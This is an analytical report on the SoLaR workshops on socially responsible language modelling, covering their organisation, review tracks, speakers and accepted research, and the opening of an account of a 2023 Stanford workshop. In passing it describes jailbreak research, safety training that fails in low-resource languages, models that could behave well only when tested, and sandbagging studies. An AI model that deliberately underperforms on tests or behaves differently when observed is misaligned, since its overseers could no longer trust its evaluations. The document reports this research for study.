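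Neither the home page nor the call for papers for the 2025 workshop lists the organisers. Authors could send questions to a shared email address. COLM required every workshop proposal to include a short biography of each organiser, so the conference's chairs knew who they were. It is unclear how many of the 2024 team stayed on.

It is also unclear who paid for the workshops. NeurIPS's listings for 2023 and 2024 and SoLaR's calls for 2024 and 2025 mention no sponsor. COLM allowed organisers to raise money for travel and other purposes, and to pass on its free registrations to speakers and attendees.

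The organisers described their purpose differently from year to year. In 2023 they wanted researchers to address the risks of language models from the early stages of development, and to discuss the effects on society with people from other disciplines. Only the 2024 description on the NeurIPS site names the AI safety and FATE communities as groups to bring together. It contains the phrase "proposed herein", so the organisers probably copied it from their application to the conference. For 2025 they returned to wording close to 2023's. They may have wanted to bring the two communities together all along and said so publicly only in 2024.

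### Submitting a paper

In 2024, authors submitted anonymous papers of up to five pages, not counting references, and could attach appendices. SoLaR encouraged them to include a "Social Impacts Statement" about the ethics of the work and its possible consequences for society, but did not require one, so a paper on a new jailbreak could omit any discussion of whom it might harm. At the 2022 ICLR workshop, by contrast, reviewers judged papers partly on their societal impact.

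Review was double-blind, which means that authors and reviewers did not know each other's identities, and authors could read the reviews afterwards.

Besides ordinary scientific papers, the organisers welcomed other kinds, including policy papers, unfinished work and position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting results. Scientific papers could be under review at NeurIPS or ICLR at the same time, but could not have already appeared at an archival venue. Non-scientific papers could have appeared before, as long as the venue was outside mainstream machine learning, so a law professor could submit a short version of a published article. This exception makes sense for a workshop meant to connect fields, since engineers may not have seen work that lawyers already know.

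Other rules suited machine learning researchers better. Five pages is normal for a machine learning workshop paper but very short for a legal or philosophical argument. Authors also had to use a conference's style file for LaTeX, typesetting software that computer scientists use but many lawyers have never used. The organisers provided a template for an online editor, which would have helped.

SoLaR's *Submission Guide* (2025) repeats these rules almost word for word. Its main addition is that all papers would be non-archival, which COLM asked of all its workshops. Authors waited 27 days for a decision, two more than in 2024.

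The list of topics also stayed the same in both years, with nine general topics and four more for the sociotechnical track. The 2025 organisers reused the list of example papers too, the newest of which dates from April 2024, more than a year before submissions closed in June 2025. Authors could still submit work on newer subjects, because both calls also covered "LM-based agents" and other related systems. But the organisers missed a chance to point authors towards the problems that had become urgent since the previous workshop.

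### Two tracks with separate reviewers

The first SoLaR workshop already invited papers from philosophy, law and policy. NeurIPS's description of it doesn't mention tracks or separate reviewers, but the workshop may still have had them. The 2024 call for papers is the first clear evidence of two tracks.

The technical track was mainly for quantitative work, such as machine learning experiments, algorithms and mathematical theory. The sociotechnical track was for work on how language models affect society, including qualitative studies, policy proposals and conceptual analysis. Authors could submit position papers to either track.

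The organisers advised that a paper suitable for FAccT or AIES would suit the sociotechnical track. This was only a rough guide, because both conferences also publish quantitative research. *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models*, one of the call's examples of work on bias, appeared at AIES, but it reports experiments on a language model and would have suited the technical track just as well.

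In 2025, SoLaR assigned every topic to a track on its home page. The machine learning track, as it was now called, got all nine general topics:

- security and privacy;
- bias and exclusion;
- the development and deployment of language models, including crowdwork (paying many people online to do small tasks, such as labelling data);
- safety, robustness and alignment;
- auditing, red-teaming and evaluation;
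- risks from new kinds of input and output, such as images;
- transparency and interpretability;
- uses for social good, including models for languages with little training data;
- perspectives from other fields.

The sociotechnical track got economic impacts, risk assessment, regulation and governance, and the philosophical examination of ideas such as alignment and safety.

Some of these assignments are odd. The organisers said the machine learning track was for mathematical, algorithmic and computational papers, but one of their examples of research on crowdwork was *The Coloniality of Data Work in Latin America*, another AIES paper. By their own rule of thumb, it belonged in the other track. They had probably just relabelled the general list from 2024. "Risk assessment" is also ambiguous, and a FATE researcher and a safety researcher could have expected quite different papers under that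 heading. The examples include a paper on the scores courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, and *Alignment of Language Agents*.

The home page also put research with human participants in the sociotechnical track. This helped because an experiment like Wilson and colleagues' hiring study is quantitative but is not a typical machine learning paper. But the 2025 submission guide still had the 2024 definitions, so authors who read only the guide might have sent the same experiment to the technical track.

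Having a separate pool of reviewers makes it more likely that someone who knows a paper's method will judge it. A machine learning reviewer might reject an interview study for having too few participants, or a legal argument for having no experiments. With as few as two reviewers per paper, one such review could decide the outcome. A separate pool also gives philosophers and lawyers some reason to think that submitting is worth their time.

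The drawback is that people from different fields read less of each other's work. Reviewing is one of the few times a researcher has to read an unfamiliar paper closely and write down its flaws. An engineer who reviews a policy proposal can point out that nobody knows how to build what it requires. If only policy researchers review it, the engineer may first see it on a poster, after the paper is finished.

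The tracks, however, separated papers by method rather than by whether they concerned safety or FATE. A benchmark for gender bias and a defence against jailbreaks both belonged in the technical track, and a critique of labour conditions could share the sociotechnical track with a proposal for regulating the most powerful models. Using separate reviewers for each track therefore did little to keep the safety and FATE communities apart. It was more of an obstacle to the dialogue between technical and policy researchers, which the organisers also wanted in 2024. How much the safety and FATE communities mixed within each track depends on how the organisers matched papers to reviewers, since a bias paper may have gone only to specialists in bias.

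The organisers could have taken one reviewer from each pool, or asked for a short comment from the other pool that did not affect the decision. The second option would have kept most of the protection, but it would have meant more work for reviewers, who were already reading for a one-day event with no formal publication.

### Speakers and panels

The organisers had more control over the invited talks than over the submissions. The table lists each year's speakers. NeurIPS did not list titles for the 2024 talks, and SoLaR's 2025 home page gives no title for Golnoosh Farnadi's talk.

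| Year | Speaker | Main research | Talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Diyi Yang | Language technology and society | "LLM As A Cultural Interlocutor?" |
| 2023 | Deborah Raji | Audits and accountability | "Grounded Evaluations for Assessing Real-World Harms" |
| 2023 | Anton Korinek | Economics of AI | "Economic Disruption and Alignment of LLMs" |
| 2023 | Yejin Choi | Common sense and values in language models | "Can LLMs Keep a Secret and Serve Pluralistic Values?" |
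| 2023 | Andy Zou | Attacks on models | "Universal Jailbreaks" |
| 2023 | Owain Evans | AI safety | "Can LLMs reason without Chain-of-Thought?" |
| 2024 | Been Kim | Interpretability | Not listed |
| 2024 | Zico Kolter | Robustness to attacks | Not listed |
| 2024 | Rida Qadri | Culture and generative AI | Not listed |
| 2024 | Peter Henderson | AI and law | Not listed |
| 2024 | Hannah Rose Kirk | Human preferences and alignment | Not listed |
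| 2025 | Yulia Tsvetkov | Ethics of language technology | "Safety and Ethics of Agentic LLMs in Health Domains" |
| 2025 | David Duvenaud | Machine learning and AI safety | "Alignment is Not Enough" |
| 2025 | Golnoosh Farnadi | Algorithmic fairness | Not listed |

The 2023 programme was the most evenly balanced. Raji and Yang spoke about harms and culture, and Zou and Evans about safety. Evans asked whether a model can work through a problem without writing out the steps. This matters for safety because people who monitor a model by reading its written reasoning would miss anything it worked out silently. Korinek and Choi each addressed a subject that concerns both communities. Korinek's title paired economic disruption with alignment, and Choi's paired privacy with the question of whose values a model serves.

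NeurIPS's *Panel on Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research* (2023) lists five more people, with Sara Hooker as moderator and David Bau, Roger Grosse, Vinodkumar Prabhakaran and Stella Biderman as panellists. Bau studied the inner workings of models, Grosse worked on alignment and training, Prabhakaran worked on fairness and culture at Google, and Biderman led EleutherAI, a nonprofit that builds open language models. None of the five gave an invited talk, so the audience heard from more people, but the invited speakers did not debate one another on stage. The timing did not help either, because the panel took place after only two of the six invited talks, before Zou and Evans had spoken.

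The balance of speakers had shifted by 2024. Qadri's work on how image generators represent South Asian communities, which the organisers had cited in their call, was the clearest example of FATE research among them. Henderson and Hannah Rose Kirk did work that spanned FATE and safety, Henderson on law and technical safeguards, and Kirk on how people's differing preferences should shape a model. Kolter had helped to organise TSRML in 2022 and was a co-author, with Zou, of the paper on universal jailbreaks, so SoLaR had a speaker from the same line of attack research two years running.

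The organisers also changed the timetable in ways that left more room for discussion. The panel, on whether it is responsible to keep pursuing more general and capable models, now came after all five invited talks. NeurIPS did not list the panellists. Authors also got more time:

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Invited talks | 6 of 40 minutes | 5 of 40 minutes |
| Talks on submitted papers | 3 of 5 minutes | 6 of about 10 minutes |
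| Panel | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Posters | 90 minutes | 120 minutes |

Authors had 105 minutes for talks and posters in 2023 and about three hours in 2024. This seems a clear improvement for a workshop meant to encourage dialogue, because a poster session allows many conversations at once, while an invited talk allows a few questions at the end.

SoLaR's speakers for 2025 seem to have changed during the preparations. The *Speakers & Panelists* page, probably older than the list on the home page, has Lama Ahmad of OpenAI on third-party assessments of AI systems, Mandy Wang of Princeton on language models in scientific research, and David Duvenaud of the University of Toronto on what might follow if AI companies succeed. Of the three, only Duvenaud is also on the home page, where his talk has a different title.

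The change made the programme more balanced. The earlier list had no specialist in fairness, but the later one included Farnadi, who also co-wrote a paper in SoLaR's *Accepted Papers* questioning the use of language models to judge other models' output. Tsvetkov's title covered both safety and ethics in health care. Farnadi worked in Montreal and Duvenaud in Toronto, which must have made travel cheaper, though that may not be why the organisers chose them.

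### The move to COLM

The organisers gave no reason for the move to COLM on the 2025 home page or in the call, but it suited a workshop about language models. The first SoLaR was one of 58 workshops spread over two days at NeurIPS 2023, so it competed with perhaps thirty others for the same day's audience. COLM expected to host eight to ten workshops, all on the last day of its conference, so someone interested in the social effects of language models had far fewer alternatives there.

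NeurIPS and COLM also differed somewhat on what a workshop is for. *NeurIPS 2023 Call for Post-Conference Workshops* (Lin, Lourentzou and colleagues, 2023) describes a workshop as an informal place to discuss work in progress in person. COLM wanted that too, but it also asked organisers how they would help junior researchers and underrepresented groups who might not otherwise attend. SoLaR's short papers and openness to unfinished work already fit these aims well.

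The workshop may have become harder to follow remotely. NeurIPS's site links to video of the invited talks and panels from 2023 and 2024. In 2025, COLM provided no streaming and encouraged organisers to arrange their own. The 2025 programme also looks smaller, with three invited speakers and no panellists listed, but the organisers may have added people later.

COLM required anyone proposing a workshop that had already run elsewhere to explain why it was worth holding again and to include a "post-mortem" covering what had gone well, how many people had attended, and how the new plan responded to past successes and failures. SoLaR's organisers presumably wrote one about the two NeurIPS workshops. It would be very useful for judging SoLaR, but COLM did not require them to publish it.

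Moving to COLM probably brought SoLaR closer to alignment researchers than to FATE researchers. COLM listed alignment first among the main conference's topics, though it used the word broadly enough to include ordinary fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a task. FATE researchers had less reason to attend unless they worked on language models, and many study other systems, such as those that allocate welfare or credit.

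In CNTR's *We Can't Lose Focus!* (2025), a researcher describes a talk at COLM about governing a future with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual work that people do. When the speaker asked who thought that AI would not replace all the important economic aspects of society, only this researcher raised a hand. The researcher does not name the session, and a show of hands in one room is weak evidence about the whole conference. The researcher also complains that others in the field were trying to prevent future harms while police departments used biased language models and chatbots endangered children, and wanted more research centred on the people affected and tied to laws that governments can enforce. SoLaR's sociotechnical track was open to that kind of work, but many of the people who do it would have had to travel to a conference outside their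 own field to present it.

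## What research did the SoLaR workshops accept?

The three SoLaR workshops accepted 156 papers: 60 in 2023, 71 in 2024 and 25 in 2025. Most would have suited a workshop on safety alone or on FATE alone. A few addressed both communities' concerns, mainly by examining whose preferences a model learns or which users its safety training protects.

### The papers by topic

NeurIPS published abstracts for the 2023 papers, and SoLaR did the same for 2025. The 2024 list on the NeurIPS site has only titles and authors, so that year's figures are rougher.

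In the table below, each paper counts once, under the main question its authors tried to answer. "Bias and representation" covers how models and datasets treat social groups and cultures, including attempts to treat them more fairly. "Alignment methods" covers ways of training, steering or editing a model, and studies of how these methods go wrong. "Attacks and robustness" includes defences. "Conceptual work" covers papers about an idea, such as the meaning of "alignment", that don't belong under another topic. About a third of the papers fit none of the first seven topics, so the table has two more rows for them.

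| Topic | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and representation | 11 | 10 | 3 |
| Privacy and data | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Alignment methods | 9 | 8 | 3 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Attacks and robustness | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| Governance | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| Conceptual work | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Other tests of models' abilities and behaviour | 10 | 18 | 7 |
| Applications and other tools | 3 | 11 | 4 |
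| **Total** | **60** | **71** | **25** |

Bias and representation was the largest of the seven topics in 2023 and, narrowly, in 2024. In 2025 the largest was attacks and robustness, with about a quarter of the papers. Eight papers in 2023 were on interpretability, the study of models' inner workings, for instance to find which parts of a network matter when a model is told to lie. There were two such papers in 2024 and none in 2025, even though the calls for papers invited them in both years.

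SoLaR accepted four governance papers in 2023, eight in 2024 and none in 2025, unless one counts a position paper on the need to assess the environmental impact of language models over their whole life cycle. One possible reason for the drop is that governance researchers now had their own workshop at ICML. Two of its organisers, Ben Bucknall and Lisa Soder, had between them co-authored two of SoLaR's governance papers in 2023, and Soder had co-authored three in 2024. Alan Chan, a SoLaR organiser, co-authored two of the 2023 papers. With so few authors involved, the number of governance papers could fall to zero if one or two people changed their plans.

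The organisers also marked some papers as spotlights, including 16 in 2023. Bias was the largest topic that year, but its papers were mostly presented as posters. Only one of the 11 was a spotlight, compared with 15 of the other 49 papers, though a gap of that size could easily arise by chance.

These numbers depend partly on the sorting rule, and two papers from 2025 were especially hard to place. Yubin Ge and colleagues found that many models produce more biased and toxic text when a request misuses social science to present stereotypes as beneficial. Their paper mainly tests whether such prompts get past a model's safeguards, so it counts as research on attacks, but the harm is the kind that FATE researchers study. John Halloran trained models to refuse harmful instructions that attackers have hidden in online content, which counts as a defence against attacks but is also an alignment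 method.

Attacks' lead in 2025 depends on two debatable classifications. If Ge's paper were moved to bias and Halloran's to alignment methods, attacks, bias and alignment methods would have four papers each. The decline of interpretability is more certain, because no plausible way of sorting the 2025 papers would put eight in that category.

Each paper appears only once in the table, so the table also doesn't show which papers belong to both communities. About half a dozen of the 2023 abstracts clearly address both fairness and alignment or safety. Thomas Zollo and colleagues, for example, proposed a way to choose prompts that limits both the worst responses and the differences in quality between groups of users. Swanand Kadhe and colleagues found that a popular method of making a model forget some of its training data can also make it less fair. The best paper and two papers on the meaning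 of human feedback connect these concerns more directly.

### Whose preferences does a model learn?

RLHF trains a second model, called a reward model, on people's comparisons. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) asked what this model learns when people's choices depend on information it isn't given, such as who is making the comparison. They call this information "hidden context".

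One example is a chatbot that advises high school students on applying to college. Its developer asks customers whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from poorer families. Most customers are well off and would rather read something else, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. This slightly helps the majority, but some of the poorer students may never find out how they could afford college.

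To see why this happens, let $p(a,b)$ be the share of people who prefer answer $a$ to answer $b$. The standard method, the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, gives each answer a score $\hat{u}$ and uses the scores to predict these shares:

$$p(a,b) \approx \frac{e^{\hat{u}(a)}}{e^{\hat{u}(a)}+e^{\hat{u}(b)}}$$

Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the data as well as possible. When people disagree, there may be no set of scores that fits every pair. But if training uses every pair equally often, the best scores get each answer's total right:

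$$\sum_{b} \frac{e^{\hat{u}(a)}}{e^{\hat{u}(a)}+e^{\hat{u}(b)}} = \sum_{b} p(a,b)$$

(This omits a small penalty on extreme scores, which does not change the ranking.) The left-hand side is larger for answers with higher scores, so the answer with the highest score also has the highest total on the right and so wins the largest share of its comparisons on average.

This is the Borda count, a voting rule in which each voter ranks the candidates and gives each candidate one point for every rival ranked lower. Ranking the candidates by their total points gives the same order as ranking them by the sum of the shares $p(a,b)$. A developer who trains a reward model in the standard way is therefore using the Borda count to combine the preferences of the people who made the comparisons, probably without having chosen to.

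Suppose that 100 people compare two answers. Sixty prefer A, which is worth 1 unit more to each of them than B. The other forty prefer B, which is worth 5 units more to each of them than A. The comparisons favour A by 60 to 40, so training gives A the higher score, by $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$. But the average benefit of choosing A rather than B is

$$\frac{60 \times 1 - 40 \times 5}{100} = -1.4$$

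so people would be better off with B, by 1.4 units each on average. If B were worth 500 units more to the forty, the training data would be exactly the same, because a comparison records which answer someone prefers but not by how much.

With two answers, the Borda count is the same as a majority vote. With three, people can gain by lying. Add an answer C that everyone thinks is the worst, and suppose that the forty people who prefer B pretend to think A is even worse than C. The totals are:

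| Answer | Everyone is honest | The forty rank A last |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 + 1.0 = 1.6 | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 |
| B | 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4 | 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4 |
| C | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0.4 + 0 = 0.4 |

B now wins, although sixty people still prefer A. Here the lie leads to the answer with the greater average benefit, but it would work just as well if the forty hardly cared which answer won. Siththaranjan and colleagues warned that this gives people who provide feedback an incentive to misreport their preferences.

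Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the Borda count and average benefit rank answers in the same order if people's opinions vary independently and in the same way around each answer's average. The two rankings conflict when some answers matter enormously to a few people, as with the Pell Grant. They also proved that no method can always recover average benefit from comparisons alone, so a developer would have to ask how much people care as well as which answer they prefer.

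It isn't obvious that developers should aim for average benefit, either. The Borda count gives less weight to extreme preferences, and Siththaranjan and colleagues noted that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Whichever rule is better, their result shows that training on comparisons involves a choice between people. FATE researchers had been making the same point about other systems for years.

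The paper is just as relevant to safety, because hidden context can include the standard a person uses to judge answers as well as the person's identity. Anthropic had published a dataset in which people judged some pairs of answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. A reward model trained on both halves has no information about which standard applied to a given pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues gave such models pairs of answers to known jailbreak prompts, one safe and one harmful, and counted how often the models scored the harmful one higher. They also measured how often the models' scores matched people's judgments about which answer to an ordinary question was more helpful.

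| Reward model | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed with people on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| New method, both, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The method predicts a range of possible scores for each answer, not a single score. A wide range suggests that people disagree or are applying different standards. The cautious version judges an answer by the bottom of its range, so an answer that is very helpful by one standard and very harmful by another gets a low score. Compared with the standard model, this version preferred the harmful answer nearly half as often, but its accuracy on helpfulness was two percentage points lower. Without the cautious scoring, the same model preferred the harmful answer 32.1% of the time, more often than the standard model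 did. The tests covered only reward models from 2023, and a chatbot trained with one of them might behave differently.

Later researchers have accepted the link to voting and examined its limits. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey of machine learning and collective decisions, treats standard RLHF as a Borda-like rule with the Borda count's known faults. One is that it may reject an option that would beat every other option head to head, as A would in the three-answer example. The survey also cites Jessica Dai and Eve Fleisig's objection that an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model can produce a practically unlimited number of answers, and the answers that people compare change during training. Because the theorem assumes a finite list and equal attention to every pair, RLHF in practice is better thought of as an approximate Borda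 count.

### Deciding what "alignment" refers to

In *The Empty Signifier Problem*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) argued that researchers often have people vote on answers without first deciding what they are voting on. The term "empty signifier" comes from the political theorist Ernesto Laclau, who used it for words that rally people around an appealing goal because they have no fixed meaning. Hardly anyone objects to "aligning" AI with human values, but Kirk and colleagues found that researchers used the word to mean matching AI to people's wants, intentions, goals, standards, or stated or idealised preferences, which can conflict.

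Laclau's idea is also about power, because whoever defines an empty term can present their own meaning as everyone's. Developers have to give "alignment" a definite meaning when they write instructions for the people who label their data. If they don't say how they chose it, the preferences of one company or a few American workers can pass for human values.

Kirk and colleagues proposed that anyone collecting such data should answer two questions. The first is whether to ask about something broad, such as which answer is better, or about specific qualities, such as honesty. The other is whether to prescribe what the words mean in detailed guidelines or let people interpret them for themselves, which they call the descriptive approach. The answers give four kinds of dataset:

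| | Broad | Specific |
|---|---|---|
| **Prescriptive** | Labellers choose the best summary, using detailed guidance on what makes a summary good | Google's labellers judge safety by rules derived from the company's AI principles |
| **Descriptive** | Internet users pick the better of two chatbots' answers, with no definition of "better" | Anthropic's workers judge helpfulness and harmlessness as they see fit |

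The framework helps researchers interpret disagreement among labellers. Disagreement is an error to reduce if a developer wants everyone to apply one rule, but part of the result if the aim is to record a range of beliefs. Kirk and colleagues quoted a paper on training models to summarise text, which described judging summaries as subjective and, on the same page, discussed averaging away the "noise".

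They did not recommend any one of the four. Letting people use their own definitions can hide whose definitions they are, even if it may look more democratic. Kirk and colleagues pointed out that Anthropic's dataset relied on workers' own interpretations without taking account of who the workers were. Siththaranjan and colleagues used the same dataset, and the two papers found different faults in it. Nobody had defined "harmless", and training then combined everyone's definitions by a rule that nobody had chosen.

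Under the framework, a developer could report both decisions openly and still use a poor method to combine people's judgments. Kirk and colleagues said they had left out such choices. They also argued for the claim about power mainly by analogy. Their review of datasets shows that researchers use "alignment" loosely, but not that this looseness helps anyone keep power.

By 2025, researchers at SoLaR were applying similar ideas to models that learn from their own output. *The Alignment Game*, an accepted paper by Ali Falahati and colleagues, describes a repeated game between a model's owner and the public. In each round, the model produces outputs, both players filter them by their preferences, and the remaining outputs become training data for the next round. The effect of a small preference can therefore grow large. If an owner slightly favours cheerful answers, for instance, each new model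 will start from a more cheerful set of examples than the last.

Falahati and colleagues proved that training with the Bradley–Terry model, the same model of comparisons that leads to the Borda count, can achieve at most two of three goals: stability, diverse outputs, and satisfying the values of both the owner and the public. This conclusion is stronger than the one from 2023, which left open the possibility that a different voting rule would treat a minority better. But it applies to a closed loop, and developers who keep adding new human writing or feedback may be able to avoid its worst effects.

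### Safety in different languages

Zheng-Xin Yong, Cristina Menghini and Stephen Bach won the best-paper award in 2023. According to the abstract published by NeurIPS, they found that GPT-4's safety training worked much less well in languages with little training data, and that neglecting these languages, which had mainly disadvantaged their speakers, now created a safety risk for everyone.

This gave safety researchers a practical reason to care about an old FATE complaint. It also gave companies more reason to fix the problem. A company might see little profit in improving its model for a few million speakers of a neglected language, but a weakness that affects all its users is harder to ignore. However, this argument could lead a company to add safeguards in a language without making the model more useful to the people who speak it.

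GPT-4 is now an old model, so the finding is evidence about the safety training of its time. SoLaR continued to accept work on the problem, and *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI* was one of six spotlights in 2024. In 2025, the workshop accepted an early version of a study that compared the values that models express in different languages, rather than their resistance to attack.

The full version, *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (Samway, Takagi and colleagues, 2026), used GPT-4.1 to write 144 scenarios in which a government restricts a right in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The scenarios covered a minor and a severe restriction for each of 24 articles, each set in normal times, civil unrest and a natural disaster. Versions in eight languages brought the total to 1,152. Eleven models rated the restriction in each scenario from 1 (strongly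 reject) to 5 (strongly endorse) and also wrote a paragraph in response, which GPT-4.1 graded on the same scale.

Most models were more willing to accept restrictions when the scenario was in Chinese or Hindi than in English or Spanish. GPT-3.5, the oldest of them, averaged 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi. The models also accepted severe restrictions more readily after a natural disaster than during civil unrest.

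Instructions had an even larger effect than language. Samway and colleagues told the models to act as defenders of either individual rights or government authority. In English, this moved the average score by 3.10 points out of a possible 4. Gemma 3 27B, a Google model that had rejected most restrictions by default, accepted nearly all of them when told to defend the government. Claude Sonnet 4 was the hardest to steer and still averaged 2.4 under the same instruction. But it was easier to steer in Romanian and Chinese than in English, which would fit the best paper's finding if Anthropic had concentrated its safety training on English.

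The models also accepted limits on economic, social and cultural rights, such as education and social security, more often than limits on civil and political ones. Samway and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to value freedom from interference above entitlements to resources. But the three rights they were most willing to restrict were property, freedom of movement and education, and the study classes the first two as civil and political. The comparison is also uneven, with 18 civil and political articles against six economic, social and cultural ones. The average difference may be real, but it isn't a consistent ranking of one kind of right above the other.

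The measurements have weaknesses too. GPT-4.1 both wrote the scenarios and graded the paragraphs. When two people graded 100 of the paragraphs, they gave the same score only 56% of the time, but were within one point of each other 95% of the time. An automatic service translated the scenarios, and Samway and colleagues had the models' paragraphs translated back into English before grading. Their checks found that the translations mostly preserved the meaning, but they advised caution about Zulu.

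Some restrictions are reasonable, such as limiting freedom of movement by closing a road after an earthquake, so a high score is not always a fault. Inconsistency is better evidence of a problem, because the same restriction should not become more acceptable when it is described in Hindi. Samway and colleagues also found that models gave different ratings depending on whether they chose a number or wrote a paragraph. Four people rated 20 of the scenarios for comparison. None of the eleven models differed significantly from them when choosing numbers, but nine did when writing paragraphs, mostly by accepting more restrictions. The sample is small, but it suggests that a multiple-choice test can make a model look closer to human opinion than it is in conversation.

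Other authors at SoLaR addressed language inequality by building resources for the people affected. In 2025, Steinunn Rut Friðriksdóttir and Hafsteinn Einarsson presented a web application that finds biased words in Icelandic text, using a list of over 2,000 terms they compiled by hand. Dasol Choi and colleagues published a similar resource for Korean in 2023. Neither abstract mentions attacks or alignment, and in that respect both papers are more typical of SoLaR than the best paper was.

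### Papers that belong to one community

Another spotlight at the first workshop was Biasly, Anna Richter and colleagues' dataset for detecting subtle misogyny. They worked with experts from several disciplines, and with the annotators, to label subtitles from North American films. Subtitles contain colloquial remarks that a list of offensive words would miss. Other researchers can use the labels to train a system that recognises misogyny, rates its severity or rewrites the sentence.

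The other was a benchmark by Rudolf Laine, Alexander Meinke and Owain Evans that tests situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances. This knowledge can make a model more useful, but a model that can tell when it is being tested could behave well during the test and differently afterwards. One part of the benchmark tested whether models could judge what they can influence in the world, and another tested whether they could recognise if a text probably came from training, testing or real use.

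In 2023, only the most capable models did better than chance. Telling a model that it was a language model raised its scores on the first part by 9 to 21 percentage points but had mixed effects on the second. These results are from an early generation of models. By 2024, researchers at SoLaR were studying the behaviour that Laine and colleagues had worried about. Three papers in that year's list on the NeurIPS site are about sandbagging, when a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could, or about getting models to show their full abilities. Teun van der Weij and Felix Hofstätter co-authored all three.

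Biasly and the benchmark are both attempts to measure something easy to miss, but they have little else in common. Richter and colleagues needed people who could recognise a demeaning remark in context, while Laine and colleagues needed facts about how developers train and use models. The benchmark's questions had correct answers that did not depend on anyone's experience of sexism. Either team could have learned something about method from the other, but would not have needed to change its research.

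*LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) studied a traditional fairness question in depth without touching on AI safety. It tested whether language models would pass fair sentences in criminal cases. The researchers started with 1,100 Chinese court documents and changed one fact at a time that should not affect the sentence, such as the defendant's sex, the judge's age or whether the court broadcast the trial. The 65 facts they used had 161 possible values in total, which gave 177,100 versions of the cases ($1{,}100 \times 161$). They then asked 16 models for a prison sentence in months.

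Hu and colleagues measured three kinds of unfairness. A model is inconsistent if changing an irrelevant fact changes the prison sentence it gives, in either direction. It is biased if the changes tend to go the same way, for example towards longer sentences for men. It has "imbalanced inaccuracy" if its sentences are further from the real ones for some groups than for others. If a man and a woman both received 150 months, and a model gives the man 100 months and the woman 200, the model is biased, but its accuracy is balanced because it is wrong by 50 months in both cases.

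To measure bias, they estimated the effect of each changed fact while holding the rest of the case constant:

$$\ln(\text{sentence}+1) = \gamma + \alpha \cdot \text{changed fact} + \text{case} + \varepsilon$$

Here $\alpha$ is the effect of the changed fact, the "case" term accounts for everything specific to one document, and $\varepsilon$ is random variation. Hu and colleagues made 96 of these estimates for each model. At the 10% significance level, about ten would look significant by chance alone, so they calculated how likely it was that chance could explain the number they found.

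With randomness set to its minimum, changing an irrelevant fact changed the sentence in over 15% of cases on average across 15 models, and 14 of them showed more bias than chance would explain. The calculation behind that count may overstate the certainty, because it treats the 96 estimates as independent although they come from the same documents and the same model. But some of the patterns match what researchers have found in human courts. Where the defendant's sex made a significant difference, models were generally more lenient towards women, and where official registration as a rural resident did, they tended to be harsher on rural defendants.

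The models whose sentences were closest to the real ones were also the most biased. This may be partly because Hu and colleagues measured accuracy by comparison with human judges, so a model gains accuracy by copying their prejudices. None of the models predicted sentences well. Their predictions were off by about 65 months on average, usually because the sentences were too harsh.

Newer and larger models in the study were no fairer than older and smaller ones, which is a reason to doubt that the problem will disappear by itself. But most of the models were small or medium-sized and did not reason at length before answering, so the study doesn't show how today's best models would do. It also covers only Chinese criminal law. Hu and colleagues tested the models without judges, and as with the Danish recruiters, the effect on actual defendants would depend on what judges did with the advice.

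## What was argued at the Stanford workshop on sociotechnical AI safety?

The report on the Stanford workshop of 16 and 17 November 2023 includes the audience's objections, whereas most of the public record of SoLaR consists of papers and recorded talks. Valenzuela and Harding, then doctoral students at Stanford, wrote the report. They seldom name the people who objected, so it is usually impossible to tell whether an objection came from a safety researcher or a FATE researcher.

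The workshop was a stand-alone, two-day meeting on Stanford's campus. The hosts were the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), Stanford's McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, and the Machine Intelligence and Normative Theory (MINT) Lab at the Australian National University. Seth Lazar of the MINT Lab organised it with Anne Newman and Vanessa Parli of Stanford.

Stanford HAI said the workshop would gather leading practitioners of a sociotechnical approach and "crystallize" it. Valenzuela and Harding describe a somewhat different aim, a conversation between safety and FATE researchers. People who already favour a sociotechnical approach are probably easier to bring together than typical members of either community.

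### Lazar's case and Ahmed's study

Lazar had argued for the approach earlier that year in *AI safety on whose terms?*, a *Science* article written with Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office. They observed that AI companies were reportedly investing in safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harms from existing products. Governments were paying attention too, and Britain had just put £100 million into a new taskforce. Lazar and Nelson thought the field's mainly technical agenda could not answer some of the most important questions. A company might, for instance, know how to test a model thoroughly and still release it early to beat a competitor. Lazar opened the Stanford workshop with the same case for studying incentives alongside the technology.

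Shazeda Ahmed of UCLA gave the first talk, on how the AI safety community sustains itself. Ahmed called it an "epistemic culture", a community with its own terms, source texts and claims to knowledge. It has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and to longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future. Ahmed identified four activities that hold the community together:

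- Online forums record what members have learned, and organisations such as 80,000 Hours advise people on careers in the field.
- Forecasting motivates the research, especially when AI advances faster than forecasters expected.
- Research, which Ahmed considered the most important of the four, comes largely from AI companies and from nonprofits that effective altruists fund.
- Prize competitions draw in outsiders. The $100,000 on offer at the 2022 NeurIPS safety workshop fits this description.

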